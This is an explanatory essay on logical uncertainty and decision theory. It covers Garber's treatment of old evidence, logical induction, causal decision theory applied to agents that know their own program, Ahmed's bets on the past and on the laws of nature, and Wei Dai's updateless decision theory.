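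Garber's main objection to evolving probability comes from the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour had raised. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the irregularity for more than half a century. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a theory h given evidence e is P(h) × P(e given h) / P(e). The irregularity was already certain, so P(e) and P(e given h) were both 1, and the result is P(h). According to the formula, then, the irregularity could not have raised anyone's confidence in the theory. Garber's explanation is that Einstein learned something new about logic when he found that his theory implied the irregularity. Evolving probability can't account for this, because the only change it requires is to set P(e given h) to 1, which was already its value.

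Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane compared several ways to handle this problem in 2012. A theorist can require a person to have credences in fewer claims, change what counts as a possible state, or keep the ordinary standard and measure how far people fall short of it. One such measure compares the bookmaker's guaranteed gain with the size of the bet. If the digit is not a 7, a credence of 0.1 costs the reasoner $10 on a $100 ticket and a credence of 0.9 costs $90, so 0.1 is the smaller error. This is a reasonable way to grade someone afterwards, but it doesn't help the reasoner choose between 0.1 and 0.9 beforehand, because calculating the score requires knowing the digit, which the reasoner doesn't.

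### Entailments as unanalysed sentences

Garber's own solution changes what counts as a possible state. He compares probability theory to a hand-held calculator, rather than to the design for a scientific robot that expresses everything in one ideal language. A scientist enters only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand, which can include "h entails e", and the calculator ignores their inner structure. A possible state is then any way of assigning true or false to the sentences entered, so "h entails e" is true in some states and false in others, even though logic allows only one.

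Garber adds one condition to give the word "entails" some of its usual meaning. The reasoner must assign probability 0 to the case where h is true and entails e but e is false. He proves that, even in a language with infinitely many sentences, some coherent assignment meets this condition and still gives every claim of the form "A entails B" a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B a contradiction.

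Suppose two scientists are certain of the evidence e, as astronomers were about Mercury, but don't know whether h entails e. Four states remain, and the scientists might divide their credence among them as follows.

| State | First scientist | Second scientist |
|---|---|---|
| h is true and entails e | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| h is true and does not entail e | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| h is false and entails e | 0.25 | 0.35 |
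| h is false and does not entail e | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Both scientists have a credence of 0.2 in h and 0.4 in the claim that h entails e. When they learn that h does entail e, they discard the two states in which it doesn't and apply Bayes' rule. The first scientist's credence in h rises to 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375, and the second's falls to 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125. Garber has shown how a discovery in logic can support a theory without making anyone's credences incoherent. But his conditions don't make the second scientist unreasonable, so they don't explain why Einstein should have become more confident.

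Garber's conditions are also weak in some places and too strong in others. A reasoner may be certain that A entails B and that B entails C but have a credence of only 0.5 that A entails C. But the reasoner must be certain of every statement that is true under every assignment of true and false to the sentences entered. Suppose the reasoner enters 300 sentences and builds a 3-SAT formula from them. If the formula is unsatisfiable, its negation is true under every assignment, so coherence requires certainty that the formula is false. The reasoner therefore has to solve the kind of problem that made the $40 ticket hard to price. A scientist can avoid this by entering only five sentences, or by entering the whole formula as a single sentence and ignoring its structure.

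Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), argues that neither Garber's approach nor its later versions can solve the problem of old evidence, and that ordinary Bayesian theory has a straightforward solution. If Howson is right, Garber's approach fails in the application Garber cared most about. We would still have reason to allow uncertainty about mathematics, since a person with no scientific theory to test may still have to bet on a digit of pi.

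States like Garber's are often called impossible worlds, and adding them to the usual ones gives an enlarged state space. Lipman's agents also have one, because they consider states that logic rules out. For the digit of pi, the reasoner can use ten worlds, one for each value, and nine of them are impossible. The $100 ticket pays in one of the ten, so with equal credences it is worth 0.1 × $100 = $10. The contradiction in an impossible world doesn't change this value, because the world contains only the statements the reasoner puts into it, and "the ticket pays $1 billion" isn't one of them.

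It is hard to decide which impossible worlds to include. If the reasoner admits every list of statements, including lists that contain both "it is a 7" and "it is not a 7", even the $105 purchase is defensible, because in some worlds both tickets pay. Admitting only lists that contain all their logical consequences removes the impossible worlds, so the reasoner must again be logically omniscient.

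### Logical induction

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and improves these probabilities over an unlimited series of days. It starts with a large set of worlds and removes some each day as proofs arrive. It does this by simulating a betting market. MacFie also discusses a financial model of uncertainty about mathematics, in which the traders have limited computing resources.

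The market has three parts:

1. A slow process proves theorems. In the standard example, by day n it has found every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters.
2. The reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75.
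3. Traders, which are computer programs, buy and sell shares at these prices. On day n a trader may use an amount of computing time that is at most some fixed power of n.

On a given day, a trader might buy four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sell three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sell one share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The trader pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, for a net cost of $2.47.

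To value what a trader holds, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every "world", meaning every assignment of true and false to sentences that agrees with the theorems proved so far and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Many of these worlds are impossible, but the theorems proved so far don't rule them out. The trader has a net worth in each world on each day. It exploits the market if, across all these days and worlds, it never risks more than a fixed amount but its net worth has no upper limit. A series of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader that keeps to the limit on computing time exploits it.

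Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 20, the trader could have lost at most 19 × $0.50 = $9.50 in any world before then. From day 20, each share is worth $1 in every remaining world, so the trader is $500 ahead by day 1,000. Its gains have no limit, so these prices fail the criterion. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will prove. If the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B, then ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10 once the proof of "A or B" arrives.

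A bookmaker who has computed the 87,653rd digit of pi can make at most $90 from the reasoner who priced the $100 ticket at $10, and under the criterion, a single limited gain is not exploitation. But a reasoner who keeps paying $105 for pairs of tickets on one digit after another is exploitable, because they lose $5 every time and a very simple program can collect it.

Traders may look at the day's prices before deciding how much to buy, but a small change in price must never cause a sudden jump in their orders. This condition deals with sentences such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today". The sentence is true at any price below 50 cents, so a trader should buy it, and false at 50 cents or more, so a trader should sell it. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, it would buy or sell at every price. Because its orders must change smoothly, there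 is some price at which it neither buys nor sells.

The same fact makes it possible to construct suitable prices. The algorithm lists all the permitted traders and includes more of them each day. For every whole-dollar loss limit $b, it makes a copy of each trader k, scales down the copy's trades so that it can't lose more than $b, and gives the copy a weight of 2^(−k−b). It adds the weighted copies into one combined trader, which can never lose more than $2. Each day the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader can make at most a tiny profit in any world, and it shrinks the permitted profit fast enough over time to keep the total finite. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, and the prices prevent that.

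In every series of prices that satisfies the criterion, the price of each sentence provably converges to a fixed value. If it kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying at the low price and selling at the high one. The final values are also coherent. They are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute, and if the axioms show that two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

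Those properties alone wouldn't be much of an achievement, because a program that assigned 0 to every sentence and changed it to 1 when a proof turned up would end up certain of exactly the theorems. Logical induction is more interesting because it often assigns good credences long before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although this can't be proved from the axioms in general, and takes 2^n days to run on input n. For each n, the sentence "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down but very slow to check. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n still approaches $1 as n grows. Otherwise, a trader that detected the pattern could keep buying underpriced shares, wait for the program to finish and collect the payout. The prices for the outputs 0, 1 and 2 must also come to add up to $1, even while the reasoner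 has no idea which output is correct.

No computable method can have every property that philosophers have asked for. In 1964 Gaifman suggested that as someone confirms more and more cases of a general claim, approaching all of them, their confidence in the claim should approach certainty. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that no computable method can do this and also end up with coherent credences. Under logical induction, if Goldbach's conjecture is true but the axioms can't prove it, its price will stay below $1 for ever, however many even numbers are found to satisfy it.

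### Digits of pi and P versus NP

Logical induction can be applied to a list of sentences about pi, in which the nth sentence states that a certain extremely distant digit is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues pick the positions with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the fourth position is far too large to write out in digits. Each sentence is easy to write down, but checking the nth one takes far longer than n days. If the digits look random to the traders, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents.

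"Look random" here means exactly that no trader's method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out an endless part of the list in which 7s make up more or less than a tenth. If the market charged 15 cents for each sentence, a trader could sell shares, wait for the digits and pay out $1 on about one in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents a share. The trader would have to limit how many unresolved bets it held at a time, in case of a run of 7s. If a trader found a formula that predicted the digits, the prices would come to reflect the formula instead. The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that pi has no such formula. When the proof process reaches a particular digit, the price for that digit goes to 0 or 1.

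But a reasoner with correct credences can still have a bad record at times. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a list of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. In each block, a distant digit of pi decides whether the sentences are all true or all false. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give each sentence a credence of 0.5. If the sentences in the block of a billion turn out to be true, at least 90 per cent of the sentences so far will have been true, and the reasoner will look badly miscalibrated. After the next block, the record may look just as bad in the opposite direction.

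All these results concern what happens eventually, and no program can calculate how long that takes for every sentence. Suppose a program could name, for each sentence and margin of error, a day after which the sentence's price would always be within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. Someone could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the price was ever outside a margin after the day named for it. The search would find a proof of every theorem. The price of every other sentence settles below $1, so it would eventually fail the check for some margin. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, so no program can name these days.

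The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It doesn't choose which questions are worth thinking about, which Savage's bettor would have to do, and it doesn't choose acts. Decision rules that use its credences need further assumptions.

Logical induction gives almost no guidance about a single claim such as P = NP. If the axioms prove the claim, its price will approach $1, and if they refute it, the price will approach $0. If they do neither, the price will settle strictly in between. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it satisfies the logical induction criterion. Someone could set every price to $0 on day 23, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2", and the market would still satisfy it. The criterion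 therefore allows a price of either 3 cents or 97 cents for P = NP today. It also gives no reason to praise or fault the changes Aaronson made to his own credence.

Logical relations to other claims help only a little. P = NP implies that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, so the final price of "P = NP" can't be higher than the final price of "the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false". Now that there is a proof that the hypothesis is false, that ceiling is $1, which rules nothing out.

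The theorem about digits doesn't apply to P = NP either, because it needs an endless list of similar claims, and P = NP belongs to many lists. Gasarch's list of four hardness conjectures, three of them now refuted, might suggest a lower credence that P differs from NP. But the list is very short, and three conjectures that failed in the same season may be more like one of the blocks above than like three separate coin tosses. Logical induction has no rule for weighing such considerations on a given day. If someone ran the algorithm, the price it produced would depend on how many days it had run and on the order in which the programmer had listed the traders.

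MacFie finds a similar element of choice in the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's idea of "semi-rigorous proofs", which would establish a theorem only with high probability. MacFie argues that such proofs would be inherently subjective, since two people could disagree about how probable the same evidence makes a theorem.

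## What does logical uncertainty require of causal decision theory?

A CDT agent compares the effects of its possible acts, and no act causes a mathematical fact. CDT is therefore easy to apply when the agent is uncertain about most unproved mathematics, because it can treat the unknown fact much as it treats tomorrow's weather, which it also can't affect. CDT becomes harder to apply when the fact concerns the agent's own program.

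In symbols, Lewis's formula is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

Here P(K) is the agent's credence in the dependency hypothesis K, V is utility, and Σ sums over every K. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) treat each K as a list of the outcome each available act would bring about. Newcomb's problem requires two lists, one for a full opaque box and one for an empty one.

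The formula goes wrong if the agent's acts influence which K is true. The student with an exam, for example, can't use "I will pass" and "I will fail" as her two hypotheses, because studying affects which of them is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of CDT by Brian Skyrms that avoids this by letting each K specify the factors outside the agent's influence. Mathematical facts are more clearly outside the agent's influence than anything else. The claim that 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm can be part of K because it helps determine what would happen if the agent looked for one, even though the claim itself isn't about causes.

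### A researcher choosing a project

A researcher can spend a year searching for a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT or work on a safe project with a utility of 5. Searching reduces her utility by 10, and finding an algorithm increases it by 100. We assume, very generously, that she will find an algorithm if one exists.

| | An algorithm exists | No algorithm exists |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 100 − 10 = 90 | −10 |
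| Safe project | 5 | 5 |

If her credence that an algorithm exists is p, searching is worth 90p − 10(1 − p) = 100p − 10. This is more than 5 when p is above 0.15. She uses the same p for both acts, because searching can't bring an algorithm into existence.

If mathematics settles the question, one column of the table describes a logical impossibility. A logically omniscient researcher would give that column a credence of 0 and value the search at either 90 or −10. The real researcher must give weight to both columns. Like the bettor on a digit of pi, she can limit each column to the statements that affect her payoff.

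Lewis's formula doesn't determine p, so CDT needs a separate account of credences in mathematics. At Aaronson's latest credence of 4 per cent, the search is worth −6. If her credence had instead risen from 3 to 24 per cent when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, as in the earlier calculation, the value of the search would have risen from −7 to 14, and she should have changed projects. Logical induction, which is one such account, permits both 4 and 24 per cent.

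In a more realistic version, she also needs a credence that she would find the algorithm if it exists. If that credence is one in ten, the search is worth 10p − 10, so she should choose the safe project even if she is certain that P = NP.

The Stanford Encyclopedia acknowledges that the usual principles of CDT are standards for ideal agents, and mentions work by Paul Weirich and John Pollock on relaxing them. It also distinguishes using expected utility maximisation to make decisions from using it to judge them afterwards. A critic with unlimited computing power could fault the researcher for choosing the safe project if an algorithm does exist, but the researcher couldn't have used that critic's standard to decide.

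### An agent that knows its own program

Suppose the agent is a deterministic computer program that knows its own code. The statement "this program, given this input, returns A" is an own-output claim. It is a mathematical fact, like a digit of pi, and holds whether or not any machine ever runs the program. No act causes it, so it belongs in K for the same reason the 3-SAT claim does.

But to evaluate another act, B, the agent needs V(B and K). If K contains the claim that the agent's program returns A, then "B and K" describes an agent that does B even though the program that controls it returns A. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how to construct a hypothetical situation in which a deterministic part of the world does something other than what it actually does. They thought no satisfactory theory of this existed.

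The researcher's table also contained an impossibility, but she didn't know which column it was in and couldn't have found out with a short argument. The program can immediately deduce, before computing its output, that returning A while doing B is a contradiction.

Suppose that in Newcomb's problem, the predictor ran a copy of the agent's program yesterday, on the same input the agent has today, and put $1 million in the opaque box only if the program returned "one box". Suppose also that the predictor's machine and the agent's machine both run the program without error.

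| | Program returns "one box" | Program returns "two boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 (contradiction) |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 (contradiction) | $1,000 |

The agent has to decide how to treat the two contradictory cells. It could suppose that its own machine makes an error today, so that its act differs from the program's output while yesterday's prediction stays the same. It could suppose that the program has a different output wherever it runs, which would change the prediction too. Or it could leave the two cells out.

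An agent that follows CDT supposes that its act changes while the prediction stays the same. Soares and Fallenstein describe this with Judea Pearl's causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. The agent finds the point that represents its act, cuts every arrow leading into it, sets the act to the option it is considering and follows the remaining arrows forward. No arrow leads from today's act to yesterday's prediction, so the contents of the box stay as they were, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in each column. If the agent instead changes the output everywhere, including in the prediction, as under UDT, or leaves out the cells where act and prediction contradict each other, it compares $1,000,000 for one box with $1,000 for both and takes one box.

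CDT doesn't force the agent to believe a contradiction, because the situation in which its machine slips is consistent. But the agent is certain that no slip will happen, and its case for taking both boxes relies on two outcomes it is certain it will not get.

### Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

Philosophers have debated the same difficulty in physics. If the laws of nature are deterministic, then they and yesterday's state of the world determine what someone does today, just as a program and its input determine the output. Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism* that people have no causal control over the past or the laws, but facts outside their control can logically imply what they choose. So nobody can hold both the past and the laws fixed while varying the choice.

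Arif Ahmed turned this into an argument against CDT. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, he imagines Suzie, a determinist who must accept one of two bets by raising or lowering her hand. Both bets are about the proposition P, that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, and the actual laws of nature together determine that she now lowers her hand.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
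| Raise hand | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Lower hand | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Suzie can't affect the distant past, so CDT uses the same credence r in P for both acts. Raising her hand is worth 10r − (1 − r) = 11r − 1, and lowering it is worth r − 10(1 − r) = 11r − 10. Raising is therefore worth $9 more whatever r is. But she can work out before she moves that if she raises her hand, P is false and she loses $1, and if she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1.

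The table has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, so Ahmed expects readers to object that it adds nothing. He replies that many thoughtful people would take both boxes even from a perfect predictor, whereas everyone he had asked about Suzie, in seminars and pubs, thought she should lower her hand. The example also requires only a belief in determinism, which many sensible people hold. For a program, the example requires no view about physics, because P can be the claim that the program returns "lower", and anyone with a copy of the code can offer the bets.

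Ahmed's other main case is a bet on the laws of nature. In Elga's version, from *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, D is the proposition that certain deterministic regularities, such as those of Newtonian mechanics, are laws without exceptions. The agent can endorse D by raising its hand or deny it by not raising it, and it cares only about being right. Its evidence favours D, so it should surely endorse D.

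Under CDT the agent asks what would be true if it did otherwise. The usual answer keeps the past as it was and allows a small violation of the laws just before the act. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent confident of D and thinks it equally likely to endorse or deny D, whether or not D is true. There are three possibilities:

- D is true and the agent endorses it (credence 0.45). Endorsing is right. But if the agent had denied D, something would have broken the laws, so D would have been false and the denial would have been right too.
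- D is true and the agent denies it (credence 0.45). Denying is wrong. If the agent had endorsed D, something would have broken the laws, so endorsing would have been wrong too.
- D is false (credence 0.1). Only denying is right.

Endorsing D therefore scores 0.45 and denying it scores 0.55, even though the agent is 90 per cent sure that D is true. A program that models its alternative actions as malfunctions of its machine gets the same scores for a bet on whether the machine is working properly.

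Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, blame the usual method of judging what would have happened, rather than CDT itself. One could instead hold the laws fixed and let the past differ slightly. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, accepts that this revision gives the right answer to both of Ahmed's bets. But he constructs another bet, on whether the laws and yesterday's *actual* state together determine that the agent keeps its arm down. An agent using the revised method again chooses the losing side. Elga argues that no way of supposing an act can both give the right answer to the bet on the laws and favour taking both boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on the same laws.

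### Whether the agent faces a decision at all

Howard Sobel and James Joyce defend CDT by denying that such cases are decisions. Sobel argues that an agent who knows its act is already determined can't consistently think that more than one act is open to it. Sandgren and Williamson object that this reasoning implies that people who believe in determinism never face a decision.

Joyce's version is more careful, because it depends on how the agent describes the possibilities. Someone wondering whether to carry an umbrella can divide them into rain and no rain, and neither settles what she will do. Suzie has to consider possibilities that settle what she will do, because her payoffs depend on what the past determines. In Joyce's view, she is trying to find out what she will do rather than deciding what to do. A program in Newcomb's problem could, like the person with the umbrella, divide the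 possibilities into "the box is full" and "the box is empty", treat its choice as genuine and take both boxes.

Sandgren and Williamson reply with a case in which people plainly need different advice. The past is in one of three states, and each state determines which of two bets a person takes.

| | State 1 (determines second bet) | State 2 (determines first bet) | State 3 (determines first bet) |
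|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| Second bet | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Barbara is almost certain of state 2, and Ian is almost certain of state 3. It seems obvious that Barbara should take the second bet and Ian the first, but if neither faces a decision, we have no advice to give them. Saying that there is no decision helps a programmer even less, because the program has to return something.

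According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Isaac Levi held the more sweeping view that "deliberation crowds out prediction", so agents who are still deciding have no credences about what they will do. EDT can't accept this, because it uses the probability of a state given an act, which is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the act. Joyce answers that CDT can do without such credences but that agents may have them. He grants that betting odds are a poor way to measure them, since betting on one's own act may change the act, much as a thermometer can change the temperature of the liquid it measures.

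Levi's rule would keep the claim about the agent's own output out of every K, and so keep out the contradictions too. But if an agent knows the predictor ran its program, its credence that the opaque box is full must equal its credence that its program returns "one box". If it can't have a credence about its own act, it can't have one about the box either. This does no harm in Newcomb's problem, because CDT favours taking both boxes whatever that credence is.

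It does matter in a problem called Death in Damascus. A man must spend midnight in Damascus or Aleppo, and he will die if he is in the city where Death has predicted he will be. Suppose the man is a program and Death made the prediction by running a copy of him. To compare the cities, he needs a credence about where Death will be, and under Levi's rule he can't have one. If he is allowed one, the more he leans towards Damascus, the better Aleppo looks, and vice versa. Some causal decision theorists suggest that he toss a coin whose result Death can't predict, but a program with no source of randomness can't do this.

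### Two revisions of causal decision theory

Sandgren and Williamson accept that Suzie has a decision to make, but they change the calculation. In their Selective Causal Decision Theory, the agent first crosses out every combination of an act and a hypothesis that it thinks would violate the laws. For each act, it then rescales its credences in the remaining hypotheses so that they add up to 1, and applies Lewis's formula. Suzie crosses out the combinations in which she raises her hand and P is true, or lowers it and P is false. Raising is then worth −$1 and lowering $1, so she lowers her hand. In ordinary cases the agent crosses out nothing, and the theory agrees with CDT.

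Ahmed argued that this is no longer CDT, because a causal theory has to give some weight to all four cells. Sandgren and Williamson answer that they cross out cells because trying to break the laws is futile, not because one act would be better news than another. They also want to keep the advice to take both boxes. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that they can keep it in every version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor that runs the agent's program looks like a case where they can't. If the agent is certain that both machines follow their deterministic laws without error, it should cross out the two contradictory cells, which leaves $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

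Sandgren and Williamson leave open whether the agent must be certain that a combination would break the laws, highly confident of it, or know it. If the agent must be certain, a program that assigns a one-in-a-million chance to a hardware error can't rule out any combination, so it takes both boxes and accepts the losing side of a bet on its own output. Requiring only high confidence avoids this, but then a very small change in confidence can reverse the choice.

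Ahmed also has a case in which no outcome can be ruled out. Suppose the laws give an 80 per cent chance that the past matches the agent's act. If it matches, taking the first bet loses $1 and taking the second wins $1. If it doesn't, taking the first wins $3 and taking the second loses $3. On average, the first bet loses 20 cents and the second gains 20 cents. But whichever past is actual, the first bet pays $2 more than the second, so CDT favours it.

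Kment proposes a larger change. He thinks an agent should hold fixed every fact its decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws, and evaluate each act on the assumption that the act is compatible with all of them. This gives the same values as EDT if the agent is certain that such facts determine its act, and the same values as CDT if it is certain that they don't. An agent that is unsure uses a weighted average of the two.

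The result differs from EDT in more than its causal justification. Kment imagines a choice between asserting and denying a deterministic theory L. There is a 0.6 probability that L is true and determines that the agent denies it, a 0.1 probability that L is true and determines that the agent asserts it, and a 0.3 probability that L is false and nothing determines the choice. Asserting L is incompatible with the first possibility, so the assertion is true with probability 0.1 / 0.4 = 1/4. Denying L is incompatible with the second, so the denial is true with probability 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3. Kment concludes that the agent should deny L, even though it is 70 per cent confident that L is true.

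On Kment's account, someone who is certain that past facts and laws guarantee a correct prediction should take one box. This seems to apply to a program that knows its own code and how the predictor works. Accepting this conclusion means rejecting the usual argument that taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains.

Kment's account also depends on distinguishing facts that are true in exactly the same possible worlds. Under determinism, the laws together with yesterday's state of the world and the laws together with tomorrow's state are two such facts. Kment has to separate them because a decision today may affect tomorrow's state but can't affect yesterday's. Mathematical truths raise this problem in an extreme form, because all of them hold in every possible world. A theory that treats "this program returns A" as open to choice and "7 is prime" as fixed can't base that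 difference on the possible worlds in which each is true.

### Keeping other computations fixed

A determined causal decision theorist can reject all these revisions. On this view, the agent needs credences in mathematical claims, including claims about what copies of its program return, but it keeps those credences the same whichever act it is evaluating. Sandgren and Williamson call people who would accept the losing bet on the past "die-hard causalists".

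The policy does badly when other programs resemble the agent's own. Soares and Fallenstein consider a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If a program assigns probability p to its copy cooperating, it calculates an expected payoff of 2p for cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 for defecting. Both programs therefore defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 2 each by cooperating. Cooperators also do better than defectors against an opponent that makes the same choice as they do only nine times in ten, averaging 1.8 instead of 1.2.

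Soares and Fallenstein think CDT gives the wrong advice to someone writing a program that will play against its own copy. They agree with its advice to someone who can rewrite one of the two programs after the copy is made, since that leaves the other unchanged.

Keeping the credences fixed also stops the agent from paying for good news. In another of their examples, an agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. He then asks for $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. An EDT agent that receives the request reasons that paying means there is no scandal, so it pays. It therefore receives the request 99.6 per cent of the time and loses an average of $99.6 million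 without preventing anything. A CDT agent refuses, because paying can't affect whether there is a scandal.

The policy also means that the agent does not have to work out what else would change if its program returned a different output. An exact copy would presumably change in the same way, but it is much less clear what would happen to a rough simulation, a different program that usually gives the same output, or a theorem about the agent's code. A CDT agent can ignore this question because it never supposes that its program returns something different, whereas a UDT agent supposes this whenever it compares policies.

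## Why does updateless decision theory treat its own choice as an unknown mathematical fact?

Wei Dai wanted an account of choosing that would work for a program able to read its own code. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* he calls the program S. It receives an input X, a string of bits holding all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y. Running S to find the output doesn't help, because the problem is to work out what S should be. Dai therefore asks what would follow if S, given X, returned Y instead of some other output Z. To answer, the agent has to reason from a claim about what its own program returns on a given input. Such a claim is mathematical, so the agent is doing mathematics even when it is only deciding whether to hand over $100.

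### Dai's formula

Some consequences of an output are easy to trace. If S returns Y on input X, any program that calls S with X will receive Y, and S can follow the effects through the rest of that program. Other consequences depend on logical relations between programs. For example, a program may never call S, but may call a differently written program that always returns the same output as S, or only the first bit of that output. If S returns Y, the output of the differently written program is determined too, although no signal passes between it and S.

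To connect this with the physical world, Dai treats the universe as a program that contains S. S may not know which program describes the universe correctly, so it works with a list of candidates, P1, P2 and so on. For each possible output Y, it does three things:

1. It lists the possible execution histories of these world-programs. An execution history is a full record of what happens when a program runs, and E stands for a combination of histories, one for each world-program.
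2. It assigns each combination a probability P_Y(E), on the supposition that S returns Y on input X.
3. It multiplies each probability by the utility U(E) of that combination and adds up the results.

The value of Y is therefore Σ P_Y(E) × U(E), and S returns the output with the highest value.

In Newcomb's problem there is one world-program, in which the opaque box is full or empty and S takes one box or both. Suppose P_Y gives the full box a probability of 0.95 when Y is "one box" and 0.05 when Y is "both". Taking one box then has an expected value of $950,000 and taking both has $51,000, as under EDT. But if P_Y gives the full box a probability of 0.5 in either case, the values are $500,000 and $501,000, and S takes both boxes like a CDT agent. The formula alone doesn't favour either choice, because the result depends on how the probabilities in P_Y are assigned.

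Dai doesn't explain where these probabilities come from. He assumes that S has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies them, and he calls the treatment of logical uncertainty an open problem. He even treats expected utility as a placeholder, since it may turn out to be the wrong way to deal with uncertainty about mathematics. McAllister (2011) formalizes the proposal in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, which makes the gap easy to see. Whoever specifies a UDT agent has to supply a function M, which takes an input, an output and a combination of histories and returns a probability. These probabilities only have to be non-negative and add up to 1 for each input and output, so M could assign a probability of 0.95 to the box being full for people who take *both* boxes.

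S never updates its credences on X, but it can still learn from experience. In Dai's example, S predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls, under a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose the first ball is red. S considers each prediction it could return on the input "red" and picks the one with the best average score over all the orders in which the balls might come out. Only the orders that begin with red give S that input, and in 4/9 of them the second ball is also red. S therefore answers 4/9, as a Bayesian would. S and the Bayesian disagree in counterfactual mugging, because S's answer when the coin lands one way also affects what happens when it lands the other way.

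### The line about Omega

Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short world-program. In his version Omega asks for the money on heads instead of tails:

1. Start with a balance of $100.
2. If the coin is heads, run S on the input "heads", and subtract $100 if S pays.
3. If the coin is tails, run Omega's prediction procedure on S and the input "heads", and add $10,000 if the procedure predicts that S pays.

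The heads branch is easy to evaluate because the final balance is $0 if S pays and $100 if it refuses. The agent needs its mathematical intuition for line 3, where it has to judge how the output of Omega's procedure depends on the output of S.

Let g be the probability that Omega predicts payment, supposing that S pays, and let h be the same probability, supposing that S refuses. Paying is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000g) = 50 + 5,000g. Refusing is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000h) = 100 + 5,000h. So S should pay if g is more than one percentage point higher than h.

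If Omega's procedure simply runs S, the agent can replace that call with its candidate output and find that g is 1 and h is 0. (It can't just run the procedure, because S would run Omega, which would run S, without end.) But Omega might use a different program, perhaps one that compares S's code with that of thousands of other agents. S then has to estimate how two mathematical facts, its own output and the output of Omega's program, are related. If it wrongly concludes that they are unrelated, it sets g equal to h, refuses, and gives up an expected $4,950 against an accurate Omega.

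### From single outputs to whole policies

Dai's original procedure chooses an output only for the input S has received. In 2010 he found a case where this fails. Omega copies an agent, tells one copy it is number 1 and the other it is number 2, and asks each to choose A or B without talking to the other. Each copy gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

Copy 1 has to decide what "S returns A on input 1" implies about what S returns on input 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options look worthless. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry both options look worth $10, so copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A.

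Dai's remedy, UDT 1.1, is for S to compare complete policies before using its input. Two of the four policies give different outputs for the two inputs. S picks one of these by a fixed tie-breaking rule, so both copies pick the same one and each gets $10. In McAllister's notation, M now takes a policy f instead of an input and an output. S finds the best policy f* and returns f*(X). The agent now supposes several claims about its own output at once, one for each input it might receive.

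A defender of the original version answered that S could succeed without this change if its mathematical intuition were right. If M assumes that copy 2 will choose B whatever copy 1 does, and that copy 1 will choose A whatever copy 2 does, then copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. Critics called this cheating because it puts the solution into M. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to the 0.95 that leads S to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

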